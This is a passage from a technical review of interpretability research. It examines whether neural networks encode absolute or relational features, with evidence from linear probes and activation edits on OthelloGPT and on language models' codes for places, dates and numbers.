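Since single output vectors have no fixed origin, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define concepts through differences. For them, a concept is anything that can vary by itself, such as the gender or the language of the next word. They specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A vector $\bar\gamma$ represents the concept if every pair satisfies

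$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair. The shared offset cancels in every difference. If we know that the next word is one of the two, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king" is then $\alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$, so $\bar\gamma$ works as a linear probe on context vectors.

Park and colleagues tested the definition on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The concepts included verb forms, plurals, countries with their capitals, and pairs of languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the pair's own difference pointed along it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and one of its parts, the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did.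 The French–Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

This is good evidence that differences between output vectors carry consistent meanings. But these differences are between two possible next words, not between two inputs. The quantity $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$ depends only on the current text, so under the definitions used here it can be an absolute feature of that text, such as how strongly the text favors a female noun as the next word. Park and colleagues also use pairs to define concept directions for context vectors, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Here the pairs are not needed because of the softmax, but they isolate one concept from everything else in the sentence. Park and colleagues don't apply their theory to the activations of intermediate layers, where interpretability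 researchers find most of the features they study.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the definition is also limited to concepts with two values and pairs of single tokens, and that truthfulness, for example, has no such word pairs. Lee and colleagues add that it doesn't extend naturally to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, later extended the approach to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". Measuring such a feature in a single output vector requires choosing a zero point, so *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates that first subtracts a constant vector from every output vector.

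Because the matrix $A$ can change angles, Park and colleagues also had to choose how to measure them. They chose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimated it from the covariance of the output vectors, which a shared offset doesn't affect. Under this measure, most pairs of the 27 concepts were close to right angles. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds that the right angles reported for categories and hierarchies appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. The result about parallel differences is more reliable because it was compared with random pairs.

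### What normalisation removes

Transformers normalise activations before most of their computations, and a common form of normalisation subtracts from each activation the mean of its own coordinates. Because this mean is not an average over different inputs, subtracting it does not express the activation as a deviation from a typical input.

LayerNorm takes an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, subtracts the average of those coordinates, and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square:

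$$\text{LayerNorm: } \frac{x_i - m}{s}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm: } \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x_1, \dots, x_d$. Learned scaling factors usually follow, and in LayerNorm often a learned constant too. For the activation $(1, 2, 3, 6)$, LayerNorm subtracts 3, divides by about 1.87, and gives roughly $(-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60)$. It gives the same result for $(11, 12, 13, 16)$. RMSNorm gives $(0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70)$ for the first activation and $(0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22)$ for the second.

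LayerNorm therefore removes only one direction out of what may be thousands, the one in which all coordinates change by the same amount. Like RMSNorm, it also removes the activation's overall size. Neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm uses activations from other inputs or positions, so the same activation always gives the same normalised result.

Losing the overall size restricts how a network can store a level. If an activation were only a temperature $q$ times a fixed vector, every positive temperature would produce the same output after normalisation. The network can avoid this by adding a second component of constant size. Suppose the activation is $(q, -q, 20, -20)$. RMSNorm turns it into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ at 20 degrees and about $(1.10, -1.10, 0.88, -0.88)$ at 25 degrees. The ratio of the first coordinate to the third is 1 at 20 degrees and 1.25 at 25 degrees, so the temperature is still recoverable.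 The ratio measures temperature relative to another part of the same activation, but because that part is constant, the ratio depends only on the current temperature.

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, does subtract an average over different inputs during training, but afterwards it usually subtracts a stored average. This is a fixed reference, like the mean temperature in the earlier example, so subtracting it only moves the zero point.

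### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Chance in training can also make a network's coordinates arbitrary. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small image network several times from different random starting weights. The activations formed nearly the same shape each time, but rotated or reflected, so their coordinates changed between runs while the distances between different images' activations stayed about the same.

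They therefore describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, which they call anchors. If $e_x$ is the activation for input $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the anchors, the relative representation of $x$ is

$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\; \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\; \dots,\; \cos(e_x, e_{a_n})\big).$$

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the activations leaves these numbers unchanged, so two networks can share a coordinate system if both process the same anchors, or matching ones such as a sentence and its translation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this correspondence between anchors as the condition for aligning the two spaces.

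To test the idea, Moschella and colleagues compared the vectors for about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, which had been trained on different data. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in relative coordinates based on 300 anchors.

They also joined the first half of one image network to the second half of another without further training. This swap raised the average reconstruction error from 1.58 to about 100 with ordinary activations, but only from 2.78 to 8.16 with relative representations.

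Using only similarities costs little accuracy in classification. The following scores are averages over six runs of the weighted F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall:

| Image dataset | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.91 | 97.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.19 | 90.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.70 | 87.85 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 66.72 | 68.88 |

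On three datasets of linked documents, the two versions differed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only CIFAR-100 had a clear gap, of about two points.

The near-equality is not very surprising, because in a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosines with $d$ linearly independent anchors determine an activation's direction exactly and omit only its length. The experiments show that networks can classify well from comparisons alone, but they don't show that a standard network makes such comparisons, because Moschella and colleagues built the comparisons into the networks. Once the anchors are fixed, $r_x$ depends only on the current input, so it is an absolute description in new coordinates rather than a change code.

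Relative representations still depend on the origin, because adding a constant vector can change a cosine a great deal, as "warm" and "cold" showed. Moschella and colleagues rely on normalisation to centre the activations, but LayerNorm removes only shifts that are equal in every coordinate. Subtracting the mean over many inputs before computing the cosines would remove any constant shift, as Yao and colleagues' analysis of centred activations implies.

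### A bias as a learned reference

A single unit may contain a reference of its own. Most units compute a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$, where the constant $b$ is the bias, and then apply a non-linear function. We can rewrite the sum as

$$w^\top x + b = w^\top(x - \mu), \qquad \text{where } w^\top\mu = -b.$$

Suppose a unit's only input is a temperature $q$. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −42, the unit computes $2(q - 21)$, which measures how far the temperature is from 21 degrees, a value set by training. With many inputs, $\mu$ can be any point on the boundary where the weighted sum, including the bias, is zero, and the unit measures distance from that whole boundary. The weights of one unit therefore can't identify a particular prototype.

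*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) argues that networks use their units to measure distance from a prototype. Oursland trained some networks on MNIST with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and others with the absolute value function. Multiplying the trained networks' hidden-layer values by anything from 0.1 to 2 hardly affected accuracy. But when an offset was added to those values instead, the ReLU networks kept their accuracy only if it was between −3% and +2% of a unit's range, and the absolute-value networks were even more sensitive.

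The output layer's arithmetic could produce both results. Multiplying all the hidden values by a positive number multiplies the hidden layer's contribution to every score by the same number, so the highest score usually stays the highest. Adding an offset to the hidden units changes each digit's score by a different amount, because each digit has its own weights. This arithmetic is the same whether the units measure distance or intensity. Oursland considers a similar explanation for the scaling result and concedes that the experiments can't rule out the intensity reading, partly because "intensity" has no agreed definition.

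*Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland's 2025 follow-up, instead builds the two readings into the network. Each network had a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer with one score per digit. Some designs then applied ReLU or the absolute value to the scores, and some of those also reversed the sign. Since the correct digit must end up with the highest final score, reversing the sign means that it must have the smallest value beforehand, as a distance from a prototype would. Oursland trained each design 20 times:

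| Design | Applied to the output scores | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU baseline | Nothing | 96.62% | 0.17 |
| ReLU2 | ReLU | 56.31% | 19.31 |
| ReLU2-Neg | ReLU, then sign reversal | 96.46% | 0.17 |
| Abs2 | Absolute value | 95.95% | 0.17 |
| Abs2-Neg | Absolute value, then sign reversal | 92.25% | 2.07 |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper lists the same numbers for training runs of 5,000 and 50,000 passes through the data, and elsewhere gives 47.20% for ReLU2. Every version of the figures shows a large gap between ReLU2 and ReLU2-Neg, which Oursland takes as support for a bias towards distances.

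A simpler explanation is that ReLU2 blocks learning by clipping the scores. When an output unit's sum is negative, ReLU gives a score of zero and passes back no gradient, so a unit whose sum is negative for every training image can't recover. Its digit always scores zero, the lowest possible score, and can at best tie with the others. In ReLU2, 33% of the output units were permanently inactive, and 53.5% were active for fewer than 5% of inputs.

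In ReLU2-Neg, zero is the highest possible final score, so clipping the correct digit's score to zero does no harm. The wrong digits need large positive sums, for which gradients still flow. Clipping also gives the scores a fixed zero, which ordinary softmax lacks. The baseline can predict a digit with a negative score as long as the other scores are lower.

The absolute-value designs provide a fairer test because they have no flat region in which a unit can get stuck. Abs2-Neg did almost four points worse than Abs2, whereas it should have done better if networks favoured distances. Its results also varied much more between runs. Oursland suggests that Abs2-Neg performed poorly because each digit has a single best prototype, while the unit's boundary must also pass through many other points.

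To test this, Oursland replaced the output layer with one that directly computes a weighted distance from a learned point for each digit. Accuracy rose to between 97.3% and 97.6%, and reversing the sign made almost no difference. This shows that distances are useful to compute. But the new layer has twice as many parameters per digit as the old one and was designed to measure distance, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ordinary units learn. Overall, the experiments give no good reason to think that standard networks tend to learn distances.

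### Moving the zero point does not create a change code

The zero point of a hidden feature can be as arbitrary as that of an output vector. If a layer computes $Wh + b$ from an activation $h$, we can add a constant $t$ to every activation and replace $b$ with $b - Wt$ without changing the result. (Normalising the activations before this layer usually prevents this.) Yao and colleagues show that changing a sparse autoencoder's biases can also absorb a constant shift in the activations without changing any latent's strength. An unusual origin therefore wouldn't distort a dictionary of features, but it wouldn't reveal what the features measure either.

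They also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network. They accept this, but say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The same applies to the length of an output vector and the raw score of a token. Both have definite values in a given network, but the predictions alone don't give those values a meaning.

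None of this implies that a hidden feature encodes a difference between inputs. In the earlier example, hours 2 and 3 are both at 21 degrees Celsius. Converting the four hourly temperatures to kelvins adds 273.15 to each, so these two hours still share a value. Their values differ in the change code, so moving the zero can't turn one code into the other.

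## Evidence from a board-game model: "mine or yours" instead of "black or white"

Arithmetic allows a hidden feature to encode either a level or a comparison, so further evidence has to come from trained networks. The clearest case is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, because researchers can calculate the true board after every move and check any proposed feature against it. The first team to study it probed for an absolute variable and concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. A later team probed for a relational variable instead and found a linear encoding.

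### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello begins with four discs in the centre of a 64-square board, and the two players, black and white, take turns adding one. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc may change colour many times.

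Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network keeps 512 numbers at each position, and each input token names one of the 60 playable squares. Its training data contained no colours, boards or rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

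They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network with different labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Here are the best accuracies they list for each kind of probe:

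| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe for colour scored 75%, but it had learned hardly anything about colour. On average over a game, slightly under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%.

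In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same gap. Their linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy for colour and 99.5% for ownership.

### Why a linear code can look non-linear

Let $c$ be a disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Let $t$ be the player to move, with the same signs, and let $m$ be the disc's ownership, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Colour is then the product of ownership and turn, $c = mt$:

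| Player to move | Disc | $t$ | $m$ | $c = mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black, so mine | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White, so yours | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | White, so mine | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | Black, so yours | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose an activation stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour computes a score $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black cases add up to $2\gamma$ because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores of the two white cases. Since $2\gamma$ can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can get all four cases right.

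A non-linear probe can compute colour from $m$ and $t$, because $c = |m + t| - 1$. The absolute value needs only two hidden ReLU units, one for $m + t$ and one for $-(m + t)$. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe may therefore have computed colour from two variables that the network stores linearly.

Colour and ownership are equivalent in positions where black is to move, so a linear probe trained only on those positions would do well with either label. The colour probe fails when the data mixes both players' turns. Conversely, if the network had stored colour linearly, the ownership probe would have failed, because ownership is the product of colour and turn.

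Nanda and colleagues call the choice of black and white "projecting our preconceptions". They give the example of a neuron in a model of gravity that might store the square of a distance. Its code would be non-linear for distance but linear for squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Researchers therefore need to test more than the variable people find natural before concluding that a network's code is non-linear.

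### Does the network use ownership?

To test whether OthelloGPT uses the information the probes detect, Nanda and colleagues edited its activations. For each square, they took the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the activation at every layer. If the later computation uses these directions, the network should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In each of 1,000 test cases, they took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves omitted.

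| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors after gradient-based edit | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues' gradient-based edit repeatedly adjusts the activation until the non-linear probe gives the desired output, but adding a vector once worked at least as well.

The edit is also good evidence that the feature is relational. Nanda and colleagues used the same "mine" direction for a square regardless of whose turn it was. Adding it should produce a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's. A direction that stood for black would have had the wrong effect on half of the turns.

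A linear probe can sometimes read the board from a network's activations even when editing them does not change the predictions as expected. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though the probe was close to its best there. A one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time and also had a linear code for ownership, but editing that code did not change its predictions in the expected way, so the edits did not show that the network uses the code.

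Attention gives the network an easy way to compute ownership. The players normally alternate, so the latest move and every second move before it came from the opponent, and the rest came from the player who moves next. Both Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units that do a layer's attention) that attend only to one player's moves. In Hazineh and colleagues' network, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this. Such a head can mark a disc as "mine" without any information about which player is black.

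Unlike "mine" and "yours", "empty" is an absolute feature. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether any earlier move names it, not on whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues could read it with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention, before the rest of that layer ran.

### FLIPPED, an explicit change code

Ownership is relational because it compares a disc with the player to move, but it doesn't show what the latest move changed. OthelloGPT has a separate feature for that, which Nanda and colleagues call FLIPPED. They trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so they used the F1 score, which a probe can't raise by always predicting "not flipped". The score was 74.8 at the earliest stage they probed and 97.1 at the best.

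They then subtracted the FLIPPED direction for one of the discs that had just flipped. If the network uses this feature, it should predict moves for a board on which that disc had kept its old colour. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, so it worked, though not as well as the ownership edits.

The network therefore holds a change code beside its record of the current board. But the probe result on its own doesn't show that FLIPPED is a separate feature, because of what happens to ownership labels from one move to the next. Take a white disc when black is about to move:

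| Moment | Colour of disc | Player to move | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before black's move | White | Black | Yours |
| Afterwards, if the disc didn't flip | White | White | Mine |
| Afterwards, if it flipped | Black | White | Yours |

A disc's label changes when the disc keeps its colour and stays the same when the disc flips. With the signs used earlier, the old and new labels add up to 0 for an unflipped disc and −2 for a flipped one. If attention had copied the old labels into the current activation, a linear probe could detect flips by adding the old and new ownership features, even if the model had no dedicated feature for change.

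The edit is ambiguous for a related reason. Every disc that has just flipped belongs to the opponent of the player to move, so the FLIPPED direction may overlap with the direction for "yours". Subtracting it could then work partly by weakening the disc's "yours" signal. Removing the overlap first would show how much of the effect comes from FLIPPED alone.

Some evidence for a separate feature comes from sparse dictionaries, which are trained without labels. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained them on the outputs of OthelloGPT's layers. Some of the resulting features were interpreted as "own piece" or "opponent's piece" on a particular square, and others as a move on a particular square that flips the disc above it or to its right. The move features came mainly from the early layers, and the current-board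 features from the first layers up to the middle ones. However, sparse autoencoders don't recover the board reliably. In a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, they found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) suggests how the network might work out the current board from changes. A disc always has the colour of the player who placed it or last flipped it, so the latest change is enough to determine its state. Recovering a temperature from hourly changes is harder, because every change counts towards the total. The network also doesn't need to replay up to 60 moves in eight layers. A head that attends to the moves of the player about to move can find a flip there and mark the disc as "mine", and a head that attends to the opponent's moves can mark it as "yours". Recent moves usually get more attention, so the latest flip tends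 to determine the label.

In one of Maar's examples, a layer's attention corrected square D3 from "yours" to "mine", apparently because the player to move had flipped that disc three moves earlier. To test this idea across 64,000 games, Maar kept only the average activation and the parts of the activations along the ownership and FLIPPED directions, then passed them through the attention layers. The output matched the real attention output on who owned a disc 81.8% of the time, and 76.8% of the time with the FLIPPED direction alone.

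Maar calls this a rough approximation, and it does not explain how the network computes which discs to flip. Maar identified neurons that seemed to follow specific flipping rules, then replaced all the others with their average activity. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than replacing every neuron this way.

### Symmetry explains ownership better than compression does

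OthelloGPT's use of a relational code rather than an absolute one does not support the efficient coding argument, because "mine or yours" takes as many symbols as "black or white". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out either label from the other, so neither carries more information.

An ownership code is also worse than a colour code at removing repetition over time. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so a colour code would stay mostly constant, while an ownership code reverses the label of every disc that doesn't flip. Pressure on a network to suppress predictable change would therefore tend to favour colour.

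A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game treat both players identically. A move is legal if a line runs from an empty square through one or more of "yours" to one of "mine", whoever is playing. If the network encoded colour, it would need one rule for black, another for white, and a way to choose between them. Encoding ownership lets it use one rule for both, which reduces computation in later layers but doesn't save space in the activation.

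Work on individual neurons fits this explanation. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the owner of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square, then "theirs", then "mine" along a diagonal.

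Singh and colleagues then silenced the neurons for one such pattern. With squares near the centre excluded, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when the same move was legal because of a different pattern. The trees' good fit shows that simple rules about ownership predict much of what these neurons do. It doesn't show whether rules about colour would do worse, because the trees had ownership labels but no colour labels as inputs.

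*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested two variants of Othello. In one, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. In the other, a move removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for both. In networks trained on standard Othello and a variant together, editing the network's representation of one game's board worked nearly as well with the other game's probe directions as with its own. The ownership code therefore doesn't depend on the exact flipping rule.

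A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stands for which square. The network learned the same arrangement of directions for both versions, but rotated. The two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

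All of these games treat the two players alike, so they can't rule out every alternative to the symmetry explanation. A better test would be a game in which black and white follow different rules. If symmetry explains the ownership code, colour should be easier to read linearly in such a game.

### How much the probe scores prove

A high probe score can come from simple facts about the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a predictor could do on Othello without calculating any flips. For each square, it knew whether anyone had played there, which player had done so and how long ago. Garg calls this predictor's accuracy the floor, and scores a probe by how much of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy it closes:

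$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Probe | Labels | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe for colour does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its 74% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The probe for ownership easily beats the same predictor. A predictor that estimated some of the flips would set a higher baseline, but a probe with 99% accuracy would still do much better than most such predictors. Garg's non-linear probe scored lower than the earlier ones, perhaps because it had far less training data.

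Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to probes in general. Probes can pick up accidental correlations, and they test one property at a time, so they reveal little about how a network arranges the board as a whole. Yuan and Søgaard instead trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for linear maps between their activations. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, and their activations often matched closely after mapping. The average cosine similarity between GPT-2 and BART was 0.93 when the researchers supplied matching positions. This strengthens the case that different models learn similar structure, but it doesn't favour ownership over colour, because two models that both stored colour could match just as well.

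Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, address the point about overall arrangement. A standard set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_o$ for each of the three labels, and scores a combination as

$$r_s^\top B f_o,$$

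where the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activation. It reached 99% accuracy with about 57% as many parameters as the standard probes. The label vectors needed only two dimensions, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other separating the current player's discs from the opponent's. Edits based on this probe brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. So the comparison with the player to move seems to be one component that the network reuses across the board, rather than 64 unrelated features.

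The board code still doesn't account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Perhaps the network can rely on simpler rules once few squares remain empty. The board code keeps some influence in late positions, since their edits reduced errors there from 1.988 to 0.112.

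Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the distance between activations from one move to the next, compared it with the usual distance at that point in legal games, and looked for a drop after a suspect move. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time (chance is 50%), and about 75% of the time when they measured distances between SAE feature strengths instead. This is a correlation, and many legal and illegal moves had similar scores. The distance is also a poor measure of how much the board has changed, because every disc that stays the same colour still switches between "mine" and "yours".

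Results from random games may not carry over to other training data. Li and colleagues also trained a version of OthelloGPT on about 140,000 games from human championships, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that this version can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when someone replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The evidence that networks cleanly encode discs as "mine" or "yours" comes from training on millions of random games, where memorising openings helps little and the rules are the only reliable guide to the next move.

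## Evidence from language models: positions, quantities and relations between words

OthelloGPT's relational code could come from its narrow training, since the two players are treated alike in every game it trained on. Language models train on many kinds of text, and researchers have used probes to find both absolute codes in them, such as a city's location, and relational ones, such as the space left on a line.

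### Places and dates

The best-known absolute codes are for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of each name, and similar probes to predict dates. In the largest model (70 billion parameters), the probes reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.911 for places worldwide and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, R² was only 0.359. Probes with a hidden layer did little better.

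A latitude probe could succeed even if the model had no code for latitude. If the model has a separate direction for each country, the probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than it put the city itself. Chance is 50%. For the largest model, leaving out the city's country raised this share from 7.1% to 16.4%. For release dates, leaving out a whole decade raised it only from 10.5% to 12.2%.

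When a country was left out of a probe's training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents location in its own coordinates, and that the probe has to memorise how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text could produce such a map. They assume that how often two dates or places appear together, compared with chance, depends only on the distance between them, and show that this fits real text well. They then prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such text give each word coordinates that vary as sine waves with its date or position. A linear probe can combine these waves to recover the year. Training data with only relative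 information about dates can therefore produce a code from which a probe can read absolute dates. The code for "1969" is still absolute, because it doesn't depend on any other date in the input.

In this theory, the statistics stay the same if every date shifts by the same amount or the timeline is reversed. The statistics therefore can't determine a map's origin or direction, which may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better on relative than on absolute position. The map also doesn't depend on a few direct comparisons. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months kept their circular arrangement, because many other words also vary with the season.

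A linear probe can predict the year with a high R² even if the model doesn't store the year along a single direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) revisited Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates, using the 7-billion-parameter model. It searched for any smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict, instead of only testing the year itself. It found several, so the dates lie along a curve.

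Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the models use these codes by looking for individual neurons that track place or date. They regard the results of basic interventions on these neurons as strong evidence that the models use the codes.

### The size of numbers

Studies from 2025 seemed to disagree about how models represent numbers. Some found a logarithmic scale, some a linear one, and others a separate circle for each digit. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), for example, found these circles when a model was about to answer a three-digit addition problem.

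Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 to test whether models represent numbers on a logarithmic or a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200, whereas on a linear scale the second pair is ten times as far apart. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. Cacioli argues that linear probes can still work because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. The numbers' digits also affected the distances, but less.

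The logarithmic code is absolute, because the model's activation for 200 depends on 200 alone. The code may look relational because subtracting one encoded size from another gives the logarithm of their ratio, $\log a - \log b = \log(a/b)$. But Cacioli, not the model, did this subtraction, using activations from separate prompts.

The logarithmic scale supports a version of the efficient coding argument. If small numbers are much more common than large ones, an efficient code gives small numbers finer resolution. In a sample of web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, which is steep enough to favour a nearly logarithmic scale. The statistics of the text may be enough to produce this scale, even without a constraint on energy use. Here efficiency leads to unequal spacing between absolute values, without encoding changes.

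Cacioli also shifted activations along a direction for logarithmic size while the model compared two quantities. In early layers, this had 4.1 times as much effect as shifts in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic scale was clearest, it had only 1.2 times as much. The clarity of the scale was therefore a poor guide to where the model used it.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also found that a clean representation does not ensure that a model uses it well. To answer "What month is four months after June?", Llama-3.1-8B represents 6 and 4 on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a point. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to bring these circles closer to their ideal shape, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%,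 about the same as after ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that the model needed.

More direct evidence that models use a running count comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which studied six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters as they counted items in a list. Linear probes could read the count. When the researchers transplanted activations from a prompt with a different count, the models could continue from that count.

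### Comparing two quantities

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, examined whether language models encode which of two numbers is larger as well as the size of each. They tested absolute and relative labels on the same prompts, such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?", in seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes at the end of each number to predict its logarithm. At the end of the question, they trained one probe to predict $\log_2(a/b)$, the logarithm of the ratio, and another to predict whether $a$ was larger.

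The size probes were accurate on these artificial prompts, with an R² above 0.998 for Mistral-7B, but its R² was only 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers. Even small errors matter when two numbers are close, and comparing the two size estimates did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. The ratio probe was more accurate than this comparison for every model and at every ratio. In four of the models, the probe for the larger number was much more accurate than the ratio probe.

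This is some evidence that the models compute a comparison and don't just store two sizes. However, the size probes and the comparison probes use activations from different positions, and training a probe directly on the comparison gives it an advantage. A fairer test would train a comparison probe on the concatenated activations of the two numbers, then check whether a probe at the end of the question still did better.

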